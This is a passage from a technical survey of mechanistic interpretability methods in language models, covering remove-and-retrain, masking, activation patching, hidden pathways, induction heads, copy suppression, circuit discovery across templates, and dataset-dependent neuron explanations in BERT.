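where the label depends on whether z is positive, and a is zero for all but the first four features. The other twelve contain no information about z, so the group treated a ranking that put those twelve first as the worst possible. Without retraining, removing them quickly reduced accuracy. With retraining, accuracy held until the four informative features began to disappear.

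The original model did use the twelve uninformative features, so the early loss was not the false alarm that Hooker and colleagues took it for. All 16 features share the noise η, and a linear model can use the twelve to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. A retrained model can cancel the noise with the four informative features alone, so remove-and-retrain correctly shows that the twelve are dispensable, but not that the original model ignored them.

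The researchers acknowledge that they evaluate a different network from the one they set out to explain. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the method's scores have a persistent bias related to blurriness.

### Masked words

When researchers remove a word from text, they usually replace it with a special mask token. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give a simple case where this goes wrong. Suppose someone trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then measures a word's importance by replacing it with the mask. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, which never appeared in that training. That output depends largely on the model's starting weights and training settings.

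They disagree with part of the earlier argument for retraining. If a finished model's confidence falls when someone replaces words in its input, they say, there is no doubt that the replacement caused the fall. Asking how the model would have responded if masked text had been familiar is asking about a different model. They object to explanations based on unfamiliar masked text because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, while its responses to such text depend partly on accidents such as the random seed.

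To see which ways of removing words disturb a model least, researchers trained BERT and the related model RoBERTa with ten random seeds each, then removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the words at random. Using mask tokens, or stopping the model from attending to the removed positions, disturbed the models least. Replacing words with a vector of zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than masking did. Filling the gaps with plausible words from a language model often gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method. That last result is hard to interpret because a plausible replacement word can be real evidence for a different answer, so lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the text was off-distribution.

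They addressed this by training on masked text as well, adding a copy of each example with half or more of its words removed and the label unchanged. This raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 points.

Training on masked text also changed how good the explanations appeared to be. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Hase and colleagues used random search to find a few words that would preserve a model's confidence when the rest of the text was removed. Ordinary models were 1.5 points more confident on those words alone than on the full text, while models trained on masked text were 15.4 points less confident. Hase and colleagues argue that the explanations for ordinary models looked nearly perfect because confidence is easier to push to an extreme when the input is unfamiliar.

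Unlike remove-and-retrain, this approach can explain individual decisions by the model that people will use. However, it requires control over training, so an auditor who receives a finished model cannot use it.

### Noise or a similar word

Researchers face the same choice when they use activation patching to find where a computation happens. In one common version, they damage a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", then restore the original activations one at a time to see which bring back the answer "Paris".

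*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds strong random noise to the vectors that represent a name such as "Eiffel Tower". The other replaces the name with a similar one, such as "Colosseum", so the prompt is still an ordinary sentence.

They tried both noise and swapped names on GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. They restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time (layers of ordinary neurons, which alternate with layers that move information between words). With noise, the effect had a clear peak near layer 16, which suggests that the model recalls facts around there. With swapped names, the peak was barely noticeable. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped names, depending on how many layers they restored together. On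 some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, swapping gave the sharper result.

A second task gave some evidence about the cause. GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had traced this to a circuit of attention heads, the components that copy information from one position in the text to another. Some of these heads, called name movers, attend to the correct name. On normal prompts, they gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. When the researchers swapped the names' roles, the heads' attention switched to the other name. When the researchers added noise instead, the heads split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other.

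The researchers then restored the heads that normally guide the name movers. This brought the model's preference for "Mary" back to 1.04 after a swap but only to 0.49 after noise, on a scale where 1 is full recovery. The noise had apparently also disrupted computation unrelated to which name was missing.

Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping where possible, but they don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. All the main heads that either method found belong to the known circuit, but the two methods found different parts of it and each missed some. Damaging only the second "John" missed most of the three name movers, while changing the first "John" and "Mary" usually revealed them all.

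### Activations that no input produces

Using two ordinary sentences keeps the prompts natural, but the patched network may still be in an unnatural state, because part of that state comes from one run and the rest from another. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use a circle to explain this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. Two points on the edge are c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r). Patching the first neuron from the first point into the second gives c + (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

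√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r.

Each neuron's value comes from a natural activation, but the combination lies well outside the disc. Half of such combinations land outside when the two original activations are drawn at random from the disc's edge, and about 9 percent do when they are drawn uniformly from the whole disc. The researchers prove that the same problem can occur with almost any shape other than a box whose sides line up with the neuron axes.

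In tests of three common techniques, the altered activations differed from natural ones by more than natural activations differ from one another. The techniques were adding the average difference between two classes, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping a learned set of directions.

A divergence from natural activations does not by itself invalidate an experiment. If W is the weight matrix that reads an activation h, and a change v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing later in the network is affected. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless for claims about the network's overall computation. They call a divergence "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but now influences the output. Whether a given divergence is harmful also depends on the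 claim being made. For example, someone who only wants to control a model may not care which pathway produces the output.

Their worked example adds the outputs of three ReLU units and gives the answer "A" if the total is positive. The third unit computes ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4). The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for B. The third unit is zero for all four. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two units stay at zero and the third rises to 0.5, so the answer changes to A through a unit that is never active on natural inputs. The answer for the second B activation also changes to A, but through the first unit, which is active for one of the natural A inputs.

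An effect hidden in one context may also appear in another. In an extension of this circuit, the network with the patched activation still outputs A until a separate context signal exceeds 0.75, and then it outputs C. Without the patch, it outputs C only when the signal exceeds 1.

### A dispute about one direction in GPT-2

Researchers argued over a possible hidden pathway before these definitions existed. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned that patching a single direction can create the effect it seems to reveal. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. The first value doesn't affect the output, and the second would if it weren't always zero.

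Suppose a researcher patches from x = 5 into x = 1 along the sum of the first two directions. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch produced this output by carrying the difference between the two inputs from the first value to the second, which is normally inactive. The result wrongly suggests that the patched direction stores x.

They reported a real case in GPT-2 small, using the task with John and Mary. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction whose replacement changes the answer as desired. It found one in an MLP layer that earlier work had judged unimportant. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8 percent. At least three quarters of the dimensions in such a layer have no effect on its output. When they removed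 the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, patching reduced the preference by only 13.5 percent. By contrast, a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, kept most of its effect after the same treatment (127.5 percent, down from 140.7).

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations vary both along directions that affect later layers and along directions that don't, so a faithful direction may well contain some of both. They also object that the GPT-2 patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their graded measure by arguing that several components together produce the answer, so one component can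 matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues also argue that the test rejects good explanations. In the toy network, both groups accept the third direction, (0, 0, 1), as correct. Removing its ineffective part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that moves the output from 1 only to 1.8, a fifth of the way to 5. But this result depends on the vector's length, and Makelov and colleagues define patching with a direction of length 1. After rescaling to that length, the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is exactly 5, so the accepted direction passes the test. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it makes the loss smaller. The suspicious direction also passes the test, because with a single output the effective part of every direction points the same way. The toy network therefore can't show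 whether the test is good.

The GPT-2 result is better evidence because patching one direction in the layer had an effect that patching the whole layer did not have, but it covers only one layer and one task. Makelov and colleagues expected such directions to be common in language models, but Wu and colleagues thought the evidence for real cases was weak.

### Planting hidden pathways

To settle such questions, researchers need cases where they know which route an intervention took. Liu and Chen (2026) created such cases in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Like the silent units Geirhos and colleagues added to an image network, these pathways do nothing on the natural inputs used for testing. Each planted unit computes ReLU(u·x − b), where x is the input to a later layer, u is a chosen direction, and b is set just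 above the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt.

The planted units affect the answer by writing to the output directly, driving one existing neuron, driving 64 existing neurons, or driving 128 neurons while keeping each within its natural range. Switching these pathways off shows which interventions depended on them. An intervention that gives the desired answer only with the pathways on is a wrong-mechanism success.

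Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, using two tasks. One was to continue a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". The other was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

Liu and Chen first tested the obvious warning sign, the distance between the patched activation and natural ones. The library *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) already flags patched activations that lie far from natural data, and classes them as pernicious if they also have a large effect. Liu and Chen scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the gender task, distance to the nearest natural activation and distance from the local pattern of natural activations (local PCA) scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in all four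 models, which means the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were.

This can happen because many planted pathways need only a small push to change the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. When failed interventions were included, the distances were better at picking out pathway-dominated interventions on this task, scoring 0.53 to 0.80. But a researcher about to publish an explanation is usually looking at a successful intervention. The distance that *reward-lens* uses, which accounts for how widely activations vary in each direction, scored from 0.28 to 0.82 across models and tasks.

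### Checking the rest of the network

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, looks at what happens after the patch:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the normal range of every later MLP neuron, separately for each answer.
2. Make the intervention and note the answer and its margin, which is the model's score for that answer minus its score for the alternative.
3. Run the intervention again, but force each later neuron back into the range it normally has for that answer.
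4. Divide the lost margin by the typical margin on natural prompts.

For example, if the typical margin is 4 and the forced ranges reduce the margin from 5 to 1, the score is 1. A divergence that does not affect the later layers' output scores 0, however far the activations are from those on natural data.

A variant first moves each layer's activations onto the pattern formed by the 30 most similar natural ones, then applies the ranges. The AUROCs among successful interventions, across all models and both tasks, were:

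| Test | Pathways that push neurons out of range | Pathways that keep every neuron in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Forcing neurons into their ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Matching natural patterns, then forcing ranges | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The good results in the middle column are partly built into the test, because forcing a new silent unit back to zero almost switches the pathway off. The right-hand column is the harder test. Checking one neuron at a time fails there because each value is normal and only the combination is unusual, as with the point c + (r, r). On these pathways, range forcing alone scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Matching natural patterns raised this to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but Qwen's gender task stayed at 0.48 and GPT-2's at 0.57.

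Searching for an intervention with gradient descent, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does, made the problem worse. In models with planted out-of-range pathways, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes on the gender task came mainly from those pathways, so a high success rate was not evidence about how the model normally works. In GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut that share from nearly all to under 5 percent, while the success rate fell from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. Searches that had to avoid the model's genuine signal still drew almost all their remaining successes on the gender task from the planted pathways, even with the penalty.

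### Unmodified models

Planted pathways can be used to measure how well a detector works, but not how often ordinary models contain similar pathways. Liu and Chen therefore ran their test on the four models without planted pathways and counted successes with a score above 1, meaning that unnatural activity supplied more than a typical margin. For standard interventions, the share was at most 0.8 percent in every model and task, and zero in Qwen2.5-7B.

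They also ran DAS while barring it from the direction it had found before and from the strongest directions of variation. If the model's real signal lay in the barred directions, any success would have to come from other directions. With one direction of variation barred, the search succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, and none of those successes scored above 1. The restricted searches in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B also produced no successes scoring above 1. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that a genuine signal can span many directions.

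In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task scored above 1 with one direction of variation barred, and 47 of 155 did with four barred. On the gender task the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69, and there were none on the task with John and Mary. All the cases came from interventions on the last word of the prompt and involved normally active neurons that had gone outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the true route in an unmodified model. Later layers may also react to the forced ranges in ways that exaggerate the score.

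The low counts elsewhere are good evidence only against hidden pathways that push neurons outside their ranges. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold flagged 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes when neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6 percent when they stayed within them. In Pythia-6.9B, it flagged about 1 in 1,200 of the in-range cases. At that rate, the test would have flagged about two of the 2,232 successes even if all of them had depended on pathways that keep neurons in range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last position in the prompt, so it could miss a pathway that runs through attention heads.

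## Attention heads studied on artificial prompts and on ordinary text

At each position in a text, an attention head gives a weight to that position and to every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. The head reads a vector from each of these positions, multiplies each vector by its weight, and adds the sum to the residual stream at the current position. A description of a head therefore has to cover which tokens it attends to and how the vectors from those tokens change the model's predictions.

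Ordinary text makes it hard to measure what an attention head does, because a model can usually predict the next word in several ways. Researchers have therefore studied many heads on random tokens or on a single sentence template. Some of the resulting descriptions also hold on ordinary text, but others depend on the artificial prompts.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If token B followed token A earlier and A appears again, the head makes B more likely as the next token. The usual notation is [A][B]…[A] → [B]. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the head makes "sat" more likely.

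An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. The earlier head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "sat" also records that "cat" came before it. When "cat" appears again, the induction head attends to the position after the earlier "cat" and copies the token there, "sat".

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, and if attending to a token raises the model's score for that token. They chose this definition because identifying the mechanism from a large model's weights is much harder.

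Random tokens rule out other explanations for a correct prediction. A model may predict "York" after "New" because the two words often occur together in its training data, whether or not "New York" appeared earlier in the prompt. When a random sequence is repeated, the model can predict the second copy only by using the first. The rule also applies whatever A and B are, so Olsson and colleagues expected it to work on inputs unlike the training data.

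"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. To do so, the heads would have to match similar tokens as well as identical ones. Ablation strongly supported the idea in small attention-only models, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) compared what attention heads do on ordinary and repeated text. For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, they averaged how strongly it attends from one kind of token to another across a corpus of web text. They then predicted each head's output on a passage from these averages and the passage's tokens, ignoring token order. A head's deviation is 1 minus the cosine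 similarity between its actual output and the prediction, so it is 0 when the two point in the same direction.

On ordinary text, the induction heads' deviations ranked in the bottom third of all heads in the network. Adler and colleagues then put 128-token passages of web text into the prompt twice and measured the heads during the second copy. The four largest increases in the model were all in induction heads and ranged from 0.48 to 0.64. The researchers attribute the low values on ordinary text to how rarely such repetition occurs there.

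Induction heads may still be active on ordinary text. Averaged over all heads, the deviation was 0.29 both for ordinary text and for random tokens without repetition. But shuffling the context raised GPT-2's loss (its error in predicting the next token) by 2.53 on ordinary text and only 0.20 on the random tokens, so the model was using the context of ordinary text in ways that the deviation didn't measure.

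Another score in the same work averages each head's output for a token over the whole corpus before comparing it with the prediction. This score ranks three induction heads among the top twenty on ordinary text. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, it also agreed fairly well with the test on random tokens, with a rank correlation across heads of 0.71 at the stage of training when induction heads form. Heads that complete random patterns therefore also tend to behave in ways that depend systematically on context in ordinary text.

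Ablation gives more direct evidence. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, wrote 2,000 synthetic sequences of 256 tokens. In each one, a random pair A B appeared once among filler tokens, and A appeared again at the end. Xu selected the heads that attended from the final A to B at least 50 times as strongly as uniform attention would. Four heads qualified in OLMoE 1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time. Setting their outputs to zero reduced accuracy on the sequences from 4.8 percent to 0, while removing four random heads from the same layers reduced it to 1.3 percent.

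Xu then removed the same heads while the model processed OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, at positions where the correct next token had already appeared in the passage. This reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers, and it lowered the correct token's score 13.5 times as much. On the synthetic sequences, removing the heads had reduced accuracy only 1.4 times as much as removing random heads. The effect in Pythia-410M was in the same direction.

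Xu concludes that the circuit found on synthetic sequences is the one that performs induction on real text. The experiment shows that these heads matter on real text, but other heads may contribute too. The chosen positions also include easy cases, since a word like "the" has nearly always appeared earlier in a passage.

The exact ratios are also uncertain. Even when intact, the three largest models completed the synthetic pattern only 1 to 5 percent of the time, and results with random heads can vary a lot. In Pythia-1B, nine random sets of heads gave accuracies between 0.65 and 36 percent, compared with 4.05 percent for the intact model.

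### The indirect-object task

Researchers can't use random tokens to test how a model uses the meaning or grammar of a sentence, so they often use templates instead. The best-studied example is the indirect-object task. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary". The experimenter varies the names, places and objects. Zhang and Nanda used prompts from this task to compare adding noise with swapping names.

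*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the published account of how GPT-2 small does this. The model identifies all the names, discards any that appears twice, and outputs the remaining one. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect the second "John". S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John, use this output to steer the name movers away from "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

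Researchers also found heads they called negative name movers, which consistently lower the score of the right answer. These heads look like a defect on this template, since the model would give "Mary" a higher score without them. Earlier work on induction had found similar heads, which lower the score of the token that would continue the pattern.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained these heads by studying one of them, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10), on OpenWebText, which closely resembles GPT-2's training data. They found that the head mainly prevents the model from repeating a word when it shouldn't:

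1. Earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. L10H7 attends to the earlier occurrence of "love".
3. It lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

On ordinary text, L10H7 reduces the model's overall loss. On the indirect-object template, however, the word that the name movers copy is always the right answer. They predict "Mary", and L10H7 suppresses it because it has already appeared in the prompt. Copying is also always correct in the second half of a sequence of repeated random tokens, so neither kind of prompt includes the cases in which the head is useful.

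To see where head L10H7 matters, McDougall and colleagues removed its effect and looked for places where the loss rose. The 5 percent of completions with the largest effects accounted for half of the head's total benefit. In 80 percent of a sample of these completions, a token from the context was among the model's ten strongest predictions at that point, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose scores the head lowered most.

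They also checked the weights, which don't depend on any choice of text. They calculated the head's effect on every token in GPT-2's vocabulary in an idealized setting where the head attends to a single token. For 84.7 percent of tokens, the attended token was among the ten that the head suppressed most. On real text where the head attended strongly to a token, the figure was 78.2 percent. A separate calculation showed that, for 95.7 percent of the vocabulary, predicting a token makes the head attend to that token more than to any other.

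To measure how much of the head's behaviour this account explains, the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, they kept the contributions from only the 5 percent of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. They then kept only the part of each remaining contribution that lowers the score of the token it came from.

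They then measured how far this change moved the model's predictions on OpenWebText. D_reduced is the average KL divergence between the normal predictions and those with the reduced head. D_removed is the same quantity when the head's whole direct effect on the output is replaced by its average. The share explained is

1 − D_reduced / D_removed,

which came to 76.9 percent. If removing the head's direct effect shifted the predictions by 0.010, for example, the reduced head would shift them by only about 0.0023.

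Limiting only which tokens the head could read from preserved 95.2 percent of the effect. Limiting what it could write preserved 81.1 percent, so most of the unexplained behaviour lies in what the head writes. The account worked best in the 1 percent of cases where removing the head had the largest effect, explaining 88.1 percent of that effect.

The figure is generous because the reduced head keeps the original attention weights on the tokens that remain. The experiment therefore does not test whether anyone could predict how strongly the head will act, and McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain precisely when copy suppression occurs or how strong it is. A version that also simplified how the attention weights are computed explained less of the head's effect.

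Copy suppression, the explanation drawn from natural text, also explains part of an effect researchers had seen on the template. Removing the name movers hurts GPT-2 less than expected because later parts of the model compensate, which is called self-repair. Once nothing is predicting "Mary", L10H7 stops lowering the name's score. L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, together account for 39 percent of the self-repair on this task. Judging the name movers only by the effect of removing them would therefore underestimate their contribution.

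### Circuits that change with the template

Copy suppression describes what a single head does, but researchers often want to identify a whole circuit for a task. The choice of prompt template can affect which connections they find.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose a singular verb after "The book on the table" and a plural one after "The books on the table". They defined a circuit as a set of edges, the connections that carry output from one part of the model to another. For each prompt, they changed the input in small steps from one version to the other, estimated how much each edge contributed to the change in the model's preference, and kept the edges with the largest total contributions.

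Researchers found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts from several templates. They then compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The templates formed two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none between circuits in different groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the indirect-object task and a number-comparison task, and in Pythia-160M.

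Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because people can express the same task in countless ways. They also doubt that changing a known circuit will reliably control the model when the wording is new. In one example, a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs encouraged singular verbs when they applied it to a different prompt.

Training models with very few nonzero weights did not clearly solve the problem. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in these models, but so did circuits for different tasks. The extra overlap might therefore mean only that these models used the same parts for several tasks.

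Two circuits can also look different while doing the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task close to Olsson's definition of induction. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the same five words again, and the model has to produce the target. The researchers kept the task the same but drew the words from four bands of training-data frequency. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, including some for a control condition that mixed the bands.

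The circuits differed a great deal, almost as much within a band as between bands. In Pythia-1.4B, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for two from different bands. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuit were not specialized for that band. When the researchers added them to a common core, accuracy on other bands rose 81 to 97 percent as much as it did on the band the edges came from. In every model larger than 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

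Transfer was imperfect. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from rarer words reached 92 percent accuracy on common words, while circuits from common words reached only 72 percent on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. To check their method, they trained small models to use two different rules depending on a cue, and the same procedure detected the difference.

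They conclude that a search for circuits may return one of many interchangeable sets of connections, so low overlap doesn't establish that the mechanisms differ. But they changed the words and kept the sentence structure, so the result doesn't directly contradict Wu and colleagues. Also, if the search had chosen among interchangeable connections at random, overlap within each of Wu's template groups should have been low too, and it was not. Running each group's circuit on the other group's prompts would show more clearly whether the model uses separate mechanisms.

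### A circuit that succeeds where its description fails

Nainani and colleagues tested the indirect-object circuit on prompts for which the circuit's published algorithm would not produce the right answer. They inserted "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so that both names appeared twice. The algorithm discards repeated names, so it would discard both. In another version, "Mary" appeared three times.

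They measured the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". A difference of d means that the model considers "Mary" e^d times as likely as "John". The averages were:

| Prompt | Full GPT-2 small | Published circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John" repeated | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| Both names repeated | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times, "John" twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

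When both names are repeated, the full model's logit difference of 2.12 corresponds to about an 89 percent preference for "Mary". The published circuit did even better, although its description implies that it should fail.

This success came from the method used to test the circuit. To run a circuit alone, researchers replace the activity on all other paths with averages. In the published circuit, the second "John" is the only name with a path to the duplicate-token heads. These heads therefore can't detect the second "Mary", so the circuit always suppresses "John" and gets the right answer. The researchers call this shortcut "S2 Hacking", after their label for the second mention of the subject. In the full model, some of the same heads divide their attention about equally between the two repeated names.

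Nainani's group then looked for the circuits that the full model uses on the new prompts. These contained all 26 components and 110 connections of the published circuit, plus 10 connections for each extra mention of "Mary". Wu and colleagues found much less overlap between some templates. Nainani's group started with the known circuit and added to it, which favours a high overlap, but they also searched the whole model for influential heads and found the same ones. The overlap may also be high because their prompts were close variants of one sentence.

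The parts of the circuit therefore transferred better than the explanation of what they do together. The model seems to suppress repeated names to different degrees rather than discard them. One head attends mostly to whichever name came first, and the model did better when that name was "Mary". The researchers did not fully determine how the model chooses between two repeated names.

### An agreement circuit that carries over

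Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, had more success transferring a circuit from a template to ordinary sentences. They looked for a circuit for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B with prompts such as "The key to the cabinet", which calls for "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which calls for "are". The circuit they assembled has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject respond more strongly to plural nouns. The head carries this number information to the end of the prompt, where the other eight neurons raise or lower the scores of the verb forms.

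To test the circuit, they measured the model's preference G for the verb that fits the original sentence, such as "is" over "are". Necessity is the share of G that disappears when the circuit's activations are replaced by averages. Sufficiency measures what happens when the activations come from the matching sentence with the other number:

(G_original − G_swapped) / (G_original − G_matching).

On the template, G was 3.48 for the original sentence and −3.48 for the matching one. Swapping only the circuit's activations moved G from 3.48 to −2.29, a change of 5.77, which is 83 percent of the 6.96 difference between the two sentences.

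The researchers then tested the same circuit on other sentence structures and on sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original template | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause before the verb | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause before the verb | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | 73% | 82% |

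The results on natural sentences were nearly as good as those on the template. But there were only 80 WikiText pairs, and the researchers wrote the matching sentence in each pair themselves. The circuit failed on templates with an added adverb. Yao and colleagues also say the circuit is not the model's complete agreement mechanism, because another head and some neurons at the preposition carry part of the information.

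This seems hard to reconcile with Wu's agreement circuits, which hardly overlapped between some templates. The two groups studied different models. Wu and colleagues also searched for a new circuit on every prompt and compared the circuits' connections, whereas Yao and colleagues kept one circuit and tested whether changing it still changed the verb. A circuit can pass the second test even if other parts of the model contribute differently from one template to the next.

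The circuit can also change while the behaviour stays much the same. Early in training, Pythia-1B got agreement right on 99 percent of the test pairs, but it relied mainly on two heads. A different head, the one in the final circuit, became the most important later.

### What the prompts held fixed

The two problematic descriptions both came from prompts that held something important constant. Copying was always right in the indirect-object template, so L10H7 looked harmful. "Mary" always appeared only once before the answer, so a rule that discards repeated names fitted every case. The toy unit ReLU(x1 + 10·x2) has the same problem with its natural data, where x2 is always 0. Artificial prompts can hide a dependence just as natural data can, and more prompts from the same template won't reveal it.

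The agreement prompts were better designed in this respect. A model could match the verb to the nearest noun instead of the subject, and in many sentences both methods give the same answer. Yao and colleagues balanced singular and plural forms of both nouns in the prompts they used to find the circuit, so whether "cabinet" was singular or plural did not predict the verb's form. They also changed only the subject's number within each pair of prompts. Random tokens similarly help in studying induction by removing familiar word pairs that could produce the same prediction.

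The claims that carried over were also narrow. Xu showed that certain heads contribute to predicting repeated tokens, Yao and colleagues identified one route for information about number, and McDougall and colleagues reported the percentage of one head's effect that they could explain. It is much harder to show that a set of connections is the only circuit for a task, or that a short algorithm describes everything those connections do.

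These are only a few cases, mostly in small models, and researchers may be more likely to publish a test on ordinary text when it succeeds. But checking what a template holds fixed can be easy. Nainani and colleagues found the gap in the indirect-object algorithm by adding "Mary was happy" to the prompt.

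## Explanations that depend on which natural text they came from

Anyone who checks a description of a unit on ordinary text still has to choose which text to use. Encyclopedia articles, novels and questions from a website are all natural data for a language model, but they differ in subject, length and phrasing. The sentences that activate a unit most strongly in one collection may have nothing in common with those that do so in another.

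### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, encountered this problem while looking for neurons with a clear meaning. They gave BERT 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 final-layer activations at a special token that researchers often use as a summary of the sentence.

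The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about what a particular song means. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and described a historical event. In the novels, they described a character taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Someone who had seen only one collection would have had no reason to doubt the description it suggested.

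To find out how common this is, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the strongest examples for a randomly chosen neuron, some the strongest for a random direction, and some were random sentences. Annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples. Two people judged each set:

| Sentences shown | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
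|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron (25) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction (33) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences (29) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns were real in the sense that random sentences rarely had them, but the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the collections. That average probably comes from few neurons, because the four collections have 5, 8, 6 and 6 of the 25 sets, so at most five neurons could have a set from every collection.

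Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so a coherent set of exemplars is weak evidence that a direction is a distinct unit in BERT.

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. First, each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from with high accuracy, so the top sentences from two collections come from different regions even when their activations are similar. Second, BERT puts similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and therefore share a topic, whether or not the direction has anything to do with it. Third, some annotators saw patterns much more readily than others. One found 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6.

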